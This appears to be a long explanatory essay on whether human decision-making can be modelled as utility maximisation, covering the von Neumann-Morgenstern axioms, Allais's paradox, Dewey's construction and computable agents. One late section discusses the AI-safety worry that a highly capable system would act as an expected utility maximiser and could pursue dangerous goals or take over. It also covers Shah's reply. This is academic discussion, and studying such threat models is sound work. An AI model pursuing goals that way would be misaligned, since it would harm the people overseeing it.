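# Can human decision-making be modelled as utility maximisation over a fixed set of options?

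## What does it mean to say that a person maximises utility?

Utility maximisation is the standard model of individual choice in economics and decision theory. In this model, a person compares the available options on a single scale, utility, and chooses the one that ranks highest. Economists use the model to predict what people will buy, insure or bet on. Philosophers mostly use it to work out what a rational person would choose, and psychologists have tested it for decades against what people do.

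Suppose a customer buys one drink at a café that sells tea, coffee, juice and milk. Each drink is an option, and the four she can choose from on this occasion make up the option set, or menu. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or choice-worthy. This customer likes tea best and milk least, and does not mind whether she gets coffee or juice.

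### From a ranking to numbers

Her preferences form a ranking if they meet two conditions, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that for any two drinks, she finds one at least as good as the other. If she finds each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she finds tea at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as milk, then she finds tea at least as good as milk.

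We can turn a ranking of finitely many options into numbers by counting. Each drink gets the number of drinks on the menu that it matches or beats, including itself, so tea gets 4, coffee and juice get 3 each, and milk gets 1. If she finds tea at least as good as coffee, then by transitivity tea matches or beats everything that coffee matches or beats, so tea's count is at least as high. If she strictly prefers tea, its count is higher, because it includes tea and coffee's does not. Completeness ensures that this reasoning applies to every pair of drinks. The result is a utility function, a rule that gives each alternative a number so that a higher number means more preferred. She maximises the function u if she picks a drink x such that u(x) ≥ u(y) for every drink y on the menu.

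The converse also holds. No utility function can represent the preferences of a customer who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, because the number assigned to tea would have to be larger than itself. So for a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive.

Only the order of these numbers is meaningful. In Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk can be assigned utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for the three drinks, or equally well 100, 0 and −8. The first set of numbers therefore doesn't imply that tea is three times as good as milk. Averages of such numbers are meaningless too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with two pairs of outcomes. If one pair has utilities 2 and 4 and the other has 0 and 5, the first pair has the higher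 average (3 against 2.5). Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but gives the second pair the higher average (5 against 3).

### What changes with gambles

Averages matter because many choices are gambles. Oppenheimer and Kelso (2015), in *Information Processing as a Paradigm for Decision Making*, trace the idea of maximising an average back to Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat in the seventeenth century, who multiplied each sum of money by its probability and added up the results. This rule gives an implausible value to a coin game in which the pot starts at $1, doubles with each head, and goes to the player at the first tail. A run of k heads pays 2^k dollars and has probability 1/2^(k+1), so every possible run length adds fifty cents to the average, and the average is infinite. Yet people will pay well under $1,000 to play. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging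 the utility of the money instead, because a thousand ducats matter more to a pauper than to a rich man.

Preferences between options give only an order, but Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found that preferences between gambles can be used to assign utility numbers. We can offer the café customer a choice between coffee for certain and a lottery that gives tea with probability p and milk otherwise, and vary p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 3/4, coffee's utility is three quarters of the way from milk's to tea's. If milk is 0 and tea is 1, coffee is 0.75, and if milk is 1 and tea is 5, coffee is 4. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps are fixed.

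This method presupposes that she judges lotteries by their expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries fit that description if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: her comparisons never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if she ranks one prize between two others, some lottery over the better and the worse prize is exactly as good to her as the middle one.
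- Independence: if she likes tea at least as much as coffee, then she likes "tea on heads, milk on tails" at least as much as "coffee on heads, milk on tails", and likewise for any other chance and any other shared prize.

(They also need her to treat a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall chances.)

Some people object to continuity because they say that no chance of death, however small, would be worth $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply, which is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the small risk of being killed. People most famously violate the independence axiom. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the standard example in the early 1950s. In one version, one of a hundred numbered tickets decides the prize.

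| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 2 to gamble 1 and gamble 3 to gamble 4. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. Once the 66 tickets shared within each pair cancel out, preferring gamble 2 requires 0.34·u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), while preferring gamble 3 requires it to be less.

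Allais's case counts against expected utility, which is a stronger hypothesis than utility maximisation as such. Someone who ranks the four gambles 2, 1, 3, 4 from best to worst has Allais's preferences, but her ranking is still complete and transitive, so a utility function over whole gambles fits her. Starmer (2004) explains in *Friedman's Risky Methodology* that ordering and continuity already guarantee some function that assigns a value to every gamble, and that independence adds the requirement that this value be a probability-weighted average.

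### Four claims that travel together

Saying that a person maximises utility over a fixed set of options means at least four things: she values all the options on one scale, she uses the same scale on every occasion, the options exist before she starts to choose, and she always chooses the one that is highest on the scale. These claims can fail separately, and different evidence bears on each.

The single scale fails if different considerations govern different comparisons. A buyer might compare cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty, and the philosopher Larry Temkin sees no reason why her three verdicts should then form a consistent ranking. Schwarz uses a similar example in an exercise, taken from the philosopher John Broome. A traveller called Maurice prefers Rome to the mountains, which frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores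 him. But he prefers the mountains to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. Broome's general answer is to include the context in the description of an option if it changes how the option strikes the chooser. Staying at home instead of visiting Rome and staying at home out of fear then become two different options, and the preferences no longer form a circle. But "home" is then no longer a single option that appears in both choices, so this repair keeps the scale by relaxing what counts as a fixed set of options.

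Most of what the model claims is that a person's preferences are stable across occasions. A single purchase can hardly contradict it, because if a customer buys milk, one can always reply that milk ranked highest at that moment. As Starmer points out, the axioms mostly concern consistency between choices, so everyday life seldom tests them. To check transitivity for three gambles, an observer has to see the same person choose between each of the three possible pairs while her tastes stay the same.

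Where the options come from gets less attention in the theory, which starts from a given set. That set is usually much bigger than any menu. Leonard Savage's 1954 version of expected utility does not assume that the chooser knows the odds. It requires her to rank every "act", meaning every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world. These include an act that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains, which nobody could perform. A real customer, by contrast, may read only half the board or ask for a drink that is not on it. An observer could not tell from a ranking of all conceivable drinks which ones she had considered.

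Having a scale also doesn't guarantee that she always acts on it. If she buys tea on nine mornings and coffee on the tenth, and nothing else has changed, she can be a strict maximiser only if she is indifferent between them. A modeller could instead suppose that she makes errors, so that she is more likely, but not certain, to choose the drink with the higher utility. This keeps the stable scale but drops the claim that she takes the highest option every time. She may also have misjudged what was on offer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a person who takes an apple because he thinks the banana is made of wax, so his choice does not show that he likes apples better than bananas.

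### Summary of choices, or cause of them?

In 1948 Savage and the economist Milton Friedman hypothesised only that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", in a passage that Starmer reproduces. They called the objection that people don't consult a utility curve before buying insurance "not strictly relevant". On this reading, a utility function summarises a person's choices and need not exist in their mind. Friedman and Savage accounted for people who both gamble and insure with a utility curve on which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before over some ranges of wealth, and more over others.

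For Friedman and Savage, the hypothesis can be challenged only by its failure to predict the decisions it deals with. It does not matter whether people know the odds, how they say they decided, or what psychologists discover about their mental processes. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem makes the test more precise. Lopez-Wild explains in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* that a researcher need not search through utility functions one by one. Because the axioms are both necessary and sufficient, a person who breaks one of them is not behaving as if she maximised expected utility. Choices between Allais's gambles provide such violations. However, Friedman and Savage asked only for sufficient accuracy within a class of decisions, so unless someone names the class in advance, a defender can always say the failures lie outside it.

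The philosopher James Joyce also denies that expected utility is a recipe for deliberation. In a 1999 passage that Lopez-Wild quotes, Joyce writes that the decision maker need not have a concept of utility at all. It is enough that a third party who knew her preference ranking could represent it in the right way. Lopez-Wild groups Joyce with Friedman and Savage, which is fair in that none of them requires people to calculate utilities. But Joyce does require the decision maker's desires and beliefs to be compatible with the hypothesis that she maximises expected utility, so he assumes that she has desires and beliefs. Someone can therefore deny that people consciously calculate utilities and still think that utilities measure something in their minds.

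On the mentalist reading, utilities are real psychological quantities that help to cause choices. Some mentalists think that a person can find her utilities by introspection, and others that an observer has to infer them indirectly. Either way, much more than her choices becomes relevant as evidence. For example, a customer might follow a memorised rule: tea if it is available, otherwise coffee, otherwise milk. Her purchases fit a utility function perfectly, so the as-if reading is true of her. But if she only runs down the list and attaches no quantity of value to any drink, the mentalist reading is false of her. No record of her purchases could reveal this, so one would have to look at how she decides.

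The two readings also differ over completeness. If preference is just what a person would choose, completeness holds automatically, because she must choose something. If preference is a judgement, completeness can fail, because she may have no view on, say, whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to live to sixty, even if she is forced to choose.

Psychologists who attack utility theory are usually targeting the mentalist version. Oppenheimer and Kelso argue that models of choice should start from memory, attention and perception, and they compare the successive amendments to expected utility with the epicycles that astronomers added to Ptolemy's system. An as-if theorist can dismiss part of this criticism, since an extra parameter is justified if it improves prediction. Some of their evidence is harder to dismiss. In one problem, people are given $200 and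 choose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing everything or nothing. In another, they start with $0 and choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Both problems offer the same final sums, $100 for certain or an even chance of $0 or $200, yet many people choose differently in the two. If the options are final sums of money, utility theory fails to predict these choices, which counts against both the mentalist and the as-if readings.

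Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, observes that philosophers typically favour the mentalist reading, while economists typically treat utilities as mere representations of preference. He argues that the mentalist reading is better for describing people, but that using the theory to advise them requires the economists' reading. If he is right, economists who set out to describe behaviour have mostly chosen the less suitable reading.

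### How people choose and how they ought to

Advice on how to choose is different from a description of how people choose, but arguments for one are often used to support the other. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea should be willing to pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps she has the drink she started with and less money. This is a reason to avoid circular preferences, but it isn't evidence that people do avoid them.

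Friedman and Savage tried to bridge this gap in 1952 by arguing that the axioms' appeal on reflection is some reason to suppose that people tend not to violate them flagrantly. Starmer objects that this argument assumes people rarely act against principles they would not deliberately break, and that this assumption needs evidence. One way to get that evidence would be to study how the mind governs choice, which the as-if reading was supposed to make unnecessary. Allais's gambles cast doubt on the assumption, because many people find independence compelling in the abstract and many choose gambles 2 and 3. Decision theorists still disagree about whether those choices are irrational, but a description of human choice has to account for them either way.

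## Can every computable agent be described by a utility function?

A customer whose preferences run in a circle has no utility function over drinks. But Tim Tyler argued for years in online debates that every computable agent has a utility function, people included. An agent is computable if a program could calculate its next action from everything it has observed and done so far. Daniel Dewey reached the same conclusion in a draft of *Learning What to Value* (2011), which Tyler (2011) recommended on Usenet that April.

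Dewey wanted to show that all machines that maximise a utility function have some behaviour in common. He could not, because one can rewrite any agent as a machine of this kind. His proof of this takes only a few lines and appears in the draft of Dewey (2011). He had to cut four pages for the six-page version in the conference proceedings, and the proof seems to have been among the cuts.

### Dewey's construction

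Suppose an agent acts in rounds. In each round it takes an action and then receives an observation. Its history is the list of all actions and observations so far. The agent is a rule, A, that assigns an action to every history, so after history h it takes the action A(h).

One such rule might be followed by a café customer who orders tea on her first visit and afterwards orders whichever of tea and coffee she did not have last time. No ranking of the two drinks produces this behaviour, since she would have to prefer tea on some days and coffee on others. Dewey's method gives her a utility function in three steps:

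1. Take a whole history and compare each action in it with the action that A prescribes for the part of the history before it.
2. Give the history a utility of 1 if every action matches, and 0 if any action does not. For this customer "tea, coffee, tea" gets 1, and "tea, tea, coffee" gets 0.
3. Build a new agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

The new agent behaves exactly as A does. Suppose that all its actions so far have matched the rule. If it now does A(h) and keeps following the rule, the finished history will score 1 whatever it observes, because the score depends only on whether its actions fit the rule. The expected utility is therefore 1, whatever the agent expects to observe. Any other action creates a permanent mismatch, so its expected utility is 0, and the agent does A(h). The same reasoning applies in every round, starting with the first, when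 there are no earlier actions to mismatch.

Under this function, every possible continuation after a single slip scores 0, so a maximiser has no reason to go back to the rule. Rohin Shah fixes this in his essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* by giving utility to each action separately: U(h, a) is 1 if the rule prescribes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then maximises the total over all rounds. A customer who slips on the third of ten visits can still score 9, but only if she follows the rule on the remaining seven.

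Shah applies the construction to a robot that constantly twitches and to an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A". It also fits an agent that follows a rule generated at random in advance, which assigns an arbitrary action to every history. Shah notes that it is hard to see the robot or the random rule-follower as having any preferences, yet each maximises a utility function.

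### What may the function take as input?

One of Tyler's critics answered with a counterexample. A machine faces one of three menus, each equally likely. It picks A from {A, B}, B from {B, C} and C from {C, A}. This rule is definite and easy to program, so if every computable agent has a utility function, this machine has one.

| Menu | Choice | What utilities for A, B and C would need | Utilities for menu-and-choice pairs |
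|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A | u(A) > u(B) | A from this menu: 1; B from this menu: 0 |
| {B, C} | B | u(B) > u(C) | B from this menu: 1; C from this menu: 0 |
| {C, A} | C | u(C) > u(A) | C from this menu: 1; A from this menu: 0 |

The three inequalities in the table form a cycle, so they cannot all be true. If A, B and C had equal utility, each of the machine's choices would maximise utility, but so would the opposite choice. A maximiser with these utilities therefore need not behave like the machine.

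The pairs in the last column work, but they need six numbers instead of three because choosing A over B now counts separately from choosing A over C. The critic accepted this, but complained that using six numbers just writes the machine's procedure into the utility function.

Tyler replied that a utility function surely takes in what the agent senses and remembers. Otherwise it could not represent the preference of someone who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich and would like jam next. He has a point, since few people would call this person irrational or deny that she is choosing what she likes best. But nobody had disputed that a function with richer inputs exists. The critic's claim about functions of A, B and C is true, and so is Tyler's claim about functions of everything the machine has seen and done.

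The same method works for choosers whose indifference doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Suppose a customer cannot taste the difference between one sugar and two, or between two and three, but prefers one to three. No utility function over the drinks can represent her preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(one) = u(two) = u(three) and also u(one) > u(three). A utility function over menu-and-choice pairs can assign equal utilities to both choices on each menu where she is indifferent, and a higher utility to one sugar when the menu is one or three.

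Broome's repair for the traveller Maurice splits an option in two only if the context changes how the chooser sees it. Dewey's construction splits "tea" into as many options as there are histories in which someone could order it, whether or not she would see any difference between them.

The utility function must also take the agent's own actions as inputs. If the robot's twitching doesn't affect anything it observes, a function of observations alone gives twitching and keeping still the same expected utility, so it can't explain why the robot twitches. A function of both observations and actions can explain it.

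If we restrict what counts as a utility function, some agents may no longer fit one. In machine learning, for example, the reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a numerical signal that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold, rather than simply affirming or refuting it. Dewey's construction doesn't settle whether the hypothesis holds, because the agent in it receives no such signal. The score comes from a function whose designer already knew A when writing it.

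### What computability adds

The construction so far does not require A to be computable. Any deterministic rule divides histories into those that follow it and those that don't, so a function that gives 1 to the first group and 0 to the second exists even if no algorithm can compute it.

If a program computes the agent A, we can easily write another that computes its utility function. The second program reads a history round by round and runs A on everything before each round. It returns 0 the first time A's output differs from the recorded action, or 1 if it reaches the end without a mismatch. The converse holds along histories that match A's choices, provided the agent has finitely many actions to choose from. Given a program for the utility function and such a history h, we can try adding each possible action in turn, and the one that keeps the utility at 1 is A(h).

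Some agents have actions and utilities that no program can compute. Suppose all computer programs are numbered, and in round k an agent presses a green button if program k eventually stops and a red button if it runs forever. This rule is deterministic, so it has a 0-or-1 utility function. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it stops, so no program can compute this agent's actions or its utilities.

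Tyler doubted that anything like this agent could exist. He relied on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which says that a universal computer can simulate every physical process. If so, every physical agent is computable. Lopez-Wild also thinks that humans, other animals and perhaps some algorithms are most likely computable agents. He considers this assumption realistic and quite permissive, because it allows any finite amount of time and memory.

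The assumption of computability may be even safer for people. A person lives for a limited time and can distinguish only so many experiences, so she could tell apart only a finite number of histories. A program could in principle be an enormous table that lists an action for each history. (Such a program might take far too long to run, but the computation would still be possible.) So if her choices are deterministic, computability is hardly the weak point in the claim that she has a utility function of this kind.

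### Agents that choose at random

The three-menu machine's menus come up at random, but its response to each menu is fixed. Tyler missed this when he first dismissed the machine because he thought no real device could produce uncomputable randomness. Dewey's proof already covers random surroundings, because following the rule scores 1 whatever the agent observes.

Many programs that appear to choose at random are deterministic too. A pseudorandom number generator calculates each number from a starting value, the seed. An onlooker who doesn't know the seed can't predict the program's choices. But the seed and the generator are both part of the rule A, so the construction assigns utility 1 to the action the program will choose and 0 to the others.

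Real chance inside the agent is harder to accommodate. Suppose a customer lets the decay of a radioactive atom decide her order, so that she has tea with probability 0.7 and coffee with probability 0.3. If p is the probability of tea, her expected utility is

p · u(tea) + (1 − p) · u(coffee).

This is a straight line in p. If tea has the higher utility, the best p is 1, and if coffee does, the best p is 0. If the two are equal, every p is equally good. This holds even if the utilities depend on her whole history, so no function of this kind makes 0.7 better than every other p.

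The ways around this all change the claim. For example, we could count the reading from the atom as an observation. The customer then follows a deterministic rule, such as "tea if the reading is below 0.7", and Dewey's construction applies. But this makes the source of her randomness part of her surroundings, and if that source is a process in her brain, we have moved part of her brain outside the agent.

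Alternatively, we could assign utility to the probabilities themselves. The function −(p − 0.7)² is highest at p = 0.7. This is a utility function over whole gambles, like the one that fits Allais's preferences. It isn't an average of the utilities of tea and coffee, so the customer who maximises it isn't maximising expected utility.

A third possibility is to drop the assumption that she always takes the best option. Under the Boltzmann rule, an agent chooses each option with probability proportional to e raised to the option's utility. Odds of 70 to 30 then correspond to a utility gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. This is a precise version of the model in which people make errors.

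Random choices can also hide large differences between agents. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose chance decides for any player who fails to choose. Three different machines would then each produce a random sequence of about half heads and half tails: one that never chooses, one that chooses at random, and one that plays the equilibrium strategy of mixing the two evenly. Only the equilibrium player's moves depend on the pay-offs, but an observer who sees only the sequences couldn't tell which machine produced which.

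### When does a ranking have a computable utility function?

Dewey starts with an agent's complete rule of behaviour. Lopez-Wild starts with a ranking of gambles that satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and asks when a program could compute a utility function over outcomes that fits the ranking. This question does not apply to the three-menu machine, because it violates transitivity, one of the axioms.

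If there are only finitely many outcomes and gambles, we can write down a suitable utility function. But economists often allow infinitely many outcomes, such as every possible sum of money, and every probability distribution over them. In this setting, the classical theorem guarantees that a utility function exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Its proof relies on the probability at which a mixture of a better and a worse gamble is exactly as good as a gamble in between. The proof shows that exactly one such probability exists, but it contains no procedure for calculating it.

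Lopez-Wild adds the condition that, for each simple gamble, one procedure can list everything the person strictly prefers to it and another can list everything she ranks strictly below it. A simple gamble has finitely many prizes, drawn from a list that a program can work through, and each prize's probability is a fraction. (The ranking must also be continuous, so that a small enough change to a gamble never reverses a strict preference.) His main result is that if such a ranking also satisfies the remaining axioms, the person maximises the expected value of a computable utility function.

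For example, the café customer's utility for coffee is 0.75 when milk is 0 and tea is 1. Coffee will eventually appear on the list of things she prefers to a lottery with a 0.74 chance of tea, and on the list of things she ranks below a lottery with a 0.76 chance. It will never appear on either list for the lottery with a 0.75 chance, because she is indifferent between that lottery and coffee, so a program can't find the number by waiting for coffee to appear there. But by running the lists for more and more lotteries side by side, the program can find upper and lower limits on the utility of coffee that are as close together as we like, which is enough to compute a number in the sense used in computability theory.

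The proof also shows how to calculate utilities from preferences. If the customer's preferences meet the conditions, an economist with access to her comparisons could work out her utility function and use it to predict choices she hasn't yet faced. The theorem covers only gambles with known chances, which leaves out bets on elections or share prices. In the other direction, Lopez-Wild shows that a computable utility function yields a ranking of the right kind when the set of outcomes is "computably compact", such as the sums of money from $0 to $1,000. He leaves open whether the result holds without that restriction.

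His theorem therefore requires much more than Tyler's claim does. It establishes when a program can find the utilities that a person who satisfies the axioms assigns to outcomes. It doesn't provide such utilities for a person who violates the axioms, even if her behaviour is computable.

### Does the utility do any work?

Tyler's critics complained that the utilities in Dewey's construction do not let us infer new comparisons from known ones, as the utilities in Lopez-Wild's theorem do. The new agent has to run A to find out which action to label 1. It then labels the other actions 0, looks for the highest label and performs the action it had already found. It would behave the same way without the labelling and the comparison. One critic named the result after the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

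Tyler saw no problem with the new agent containing a copy of the old one. On his definition, a utility maximiser assigns utilities to its possible actions and takes the action with the highest, and the new agent does this. Without the labelling steps, it would not be a utility maximiser and the proof would fail. He also denied that the procedure was circular, because he began with an existing model of an agent, such as one of a person, and wrapped the extra steps around it.

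Tyler is right about the circularity. If we had a program that modelled the café customer, we could run it before she reached the counter and assign the labels before she ordered. But the critics are right that the labels come after the program has chosen an action, so the wrapped model's predictions come entirely from the program inside it.

Some critics said that a human utility function would have to be extremely complicated. Tyler answered that it need be only slightly more complicated than the simplest model of a human, because the extra steps for wrapping that model are short. But the wrapping never makes the model simpler. Curt Welch, replying to Tyler on Usenet, argued that a robot that always followed one person's desires would need a reward function containing the person's entire wiring and senses, with constant updates as experience changed her brain. A history-based function wouldn't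 need the updates, but it would have to specify from the start how she would act after every experience she might have.

Tyler still thought the general framework was useful, because it lets us compare the utility functions of different agents, such as a human and a machine, and separates an agent's goals from its beliefs. A utility function can do this when it is about something other than the agent's own rule. Dewey's function can't, because it makes following A best whatever the agent believes, so the function accounts for all of the agent's behaviour and the beliefs explain none of it. When a critic asked for the utility function of a thermostat, Tyler pointed to the bimetallic strip, which bends in proportion to the temperature. This answer describes how the thermostat behaves without identifying a goal.

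On the mentalist reading, the construction does not support the idea that people maximise utility, because it would work equally well for someone who valued nothing. An as-if theorist can accept that the labels cause nothing, but Friedman and Savage wanted a hypothesis that predicts decisions, and here all the predictions come from A. Shah accepts the construction and therefore calls the claim that a machine maximises expected utility vacuous unless someone restricts which utility functions are allowed.

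## If a utility function can fit any behaviour, what does it tell us?

A description of someone's choices is informative to the extent that it rules out other choices. We can measure this for a utility function by listing every way a customer could choose and counting how many are consistent with the function.

### Counting the patterns

Suppose a café sells tea, coffee and juice but offers them two at a time, and the customer is never indifferent. There are three pairs, and she has two possible choices from each, so she could choose in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. A utility function ranks the drinks, and there are only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 rankings, so utility functions can fit only six of the eight patterns. The other two are circular: she chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, or the opposite in each pair.

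| Drinks | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit a ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 12% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

The last column is also the chance that someone who tossed a coin for every pair would look like a utility maximiser. A test with three drinks is therefore weak, because three coin-tossers in four would pass it. With ten drinks almost none would. (Economists who test purchases under budgets have to check for the same weakness.)

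A ranking also allows predictions. If a customer takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice, juice over milk and milk over water, a ranking that fits those four choices predicts the choice in each of the other six pairs of drinks. Someone choosing by coin toss would match all six predictions one time in 64.

Larger menus make the hypothesis stricter. If she also chooses from all three drinks at once (tea, coffee and juice), there are 24 possible patterns, and still only six fit a ranking. But we have to rule out indifference, because a function that gives every drink the same utility fits any pattern.

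A utility function over menu-and-choice pairs can fit any of the 8 patterns for three drinks, the 64 for four or the 1,024 for five, so her choice from one menu places no limit on her choice from another.

Between these extremes, we can compare hypotheses by how much they rule out. In Allais's problem, people choose one gamble from each of two pairs, so four combinations are possible. Ignoring ties, expected utility permits only two of them (gambles 1 and 3, or gambles 2 and 4), while a utility function over whole gambles permits all four.

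### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who sees one apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Her first choice requires u(nothing) to be greater than u(apple), and her second requires the opposite. No utility function over these two options fits both choices, yet her behaviour makes sense. Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do.

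As with the traveller Maurice, we can fix this by treating "the last apple" and "an apple when others remain" as different options. She then ranks taking an apple when others remain first, taking nothing second and taking the last apple third, so a utility function fits her choices again.

With this repair, the theory rules out fewer patterns of behaviour, but it still rules out some. Suppose she comes to dinner five times, with a different number of apples in the basket each time, from one to five. Each time she either takes an apple or does not, so there are 32 possible patterns. If an apple is always the same option, a strict ranking permits two patterns: she always takes one or she never does. If the last apple is a separate option, it permits four. If an apple from each size of basket is a separate option, it permits all 32. When only the last apple is separate, we can still predict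 that a guest who takes an apple from a basket of three will take one from a basket of five.

Broome limits redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Rudeness is a reason to leave the last apple, so the guest's two apples count as different options. For the customer who alternates between tea and coffee, tea after coffee may also count as a different option from tea after tea, since variety is a reason to value it more. But consider the machine that picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Unless something about being offered alongside C makes A worse, A is the same option on both menus, and the machine's choices are still circular.

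Broome's rule makes transitivity a real constraint on preferences again, but to apply it we have to judge what it is rational to care about before we can say whether someone's preferences are consistent. Some philosophers want to avoid that judgement, because they hold that a person may prefer anything at all as long as her preferences are consistent. Broome argues that this position is unstable, because if nothing stops her from treating any two outcomes as different, her preferences can always be made consistent and the requirement rules nothing out.

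Economists who only want to describe behaviour can ask which differences matter to the chooser, without deciding what is rational. Sen's guest could tell them, but her answer would be evidence beyond her choices, which the as-if reading was meant to avoid. Economists should also decide how to describe the options before they see the choices. Otherwise, they can explain away every failure by inventing a new option.

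### Does a maximiser have goals?

Rohin Shah's argument that maximising utility doesn't imply pursuing a goal was a response to a worry about advanced AI. The worry is that a very capable system would stop making choices that plainly waste its resources, so it would look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and such maximisers are dangerous. Shah thinks that the last step confuses maximising a utility function with pursuing a goal. His argument is short:

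1. Any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories.
2. Some behaviour, such as a robot's constant twitching, is not directed at a goal.
3. So we cannot infer that something has a goal from the fact that it maximises some utility function.

The conclusion follows, although Shah leaves "directed at a goal" to intuition. Assuming that the system is intelligent does not help either, because a machine could predict the consequences of its actions very accurately without those predictions affecting what it does. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but he points out that this is a fact about people who build machines, and the theorems about utility don't establish it.

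Shah does think that a system with an explicit utility function would usually pursue goals, because a function that someone can write down is probably fairly simple. His argument concerns inferences from behaviour alone, and it applies to people too. If all we know about a woman is that her behaviour maximises some function of her whole history, we don't know whether she wants anything.

His critics have mostly accepted the argument and tried to say what else we would need to know.

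### Snapshots and histories

One response is to restrict what utility may depend on. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, compares utility functions over the state of the world at one moment with utility functions over its whole history. In his example, a traveller pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. If her utility depends only on her location and her money, she has wasted $150, since she could have stayed where she was, but if it depends on the whole history, she may have wanted the round trip.

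A restriction to snapshots therefore rules something out, but it also rules out ordinary human goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. A snapshot may not show whether this has happened, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through. The musician would not be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering having played the rest. People who care about keeping promises or acting honestly also care about more than how things stand at the end.

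The restriction is also weaker than it looks. When the traveller gets back to San Francisco, she is older and remembers the journey. Strictly speaking, she is not in the state she started from, so her choices don't form a circle. A snapshot that contains a perfect record of the past holds the same information as a history.

To recover the circle, we have to group together states that differ only in ways we consider unimportant. Ngo gives the example of someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later. Most of us would call this inconsistent, even though accepting the second offer gives her both an ice cream and a memory of refusing one. But no axiom of utility theory requires us to ignore the memory, so we still face Broome's problem of deciding which differences count.

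Ngo later lost confidence in his two definitions, but not in his broad conclusion that Shah was right. The problem is less serious for an economist studying purchases. She can stipulate that a litre of milk is the same good from week to week, then check whether the predictions hold. Her findings apply to preferences over goods described in that way.

### Choices nobody has seen yet

A second response is to test the function on new situations. A 1-or-0 function like Dewey's can perfectly fit a record of a customer's first ten visits to the café, but that record doesn't constrain the function's values for the eleventh visit.

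A utility function that can fit any behaviour is like a curve with as many adjustable numbers as there are data points. It will pass through every point but won't help predict the next one. The remedy is to choose the function using some of the data and check it against the rest. For example, if we rank five drinks using a person's choices in four well-chosen pairs, the ranking predicts their choices in the other six pairs, and those predictions can be wrong.

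The twitching robot can be said to maximise a function that gives 1 to the actual results of its behaviour. Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, compares this to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. Both explanations would fit any outcome, so neither could have helped anyone predict what happened.

Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as an expected utility maximiser. "Best" could mean quickest. We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is usually much quicker to ask what we would do if we wanted to win. "Best" could also mean shortest. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the robot perfectly. A program that modelled the whole world and scored the consequences of every possible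 twitch would be longer and no more accurate.

The difficulty is that the quickest method depends on who is predicting. Shah replied that many people can best model a laptop as pursuing some goal, but they need not fear that it will take over the world. The shortest method does not depend on the observer, but it does depend on the programming language, which can change the length of every program by up to a fixed amount.

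People pass Fernandez's test easily in everyday life. If a friend says she wants to catch the 8:15 train, we can predict where she will be at 8:10 without knowing anything about her neurons. But Fernandez adds that such predictions may not need expected utility. It may be enough to treat a system as having something like preferences and a reasonably accurate picture of the world. So our success at everyday prediction is good evidence that people have goals, but much weaker evidence that they rank everything on one scale.

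### How long is a human utility function?

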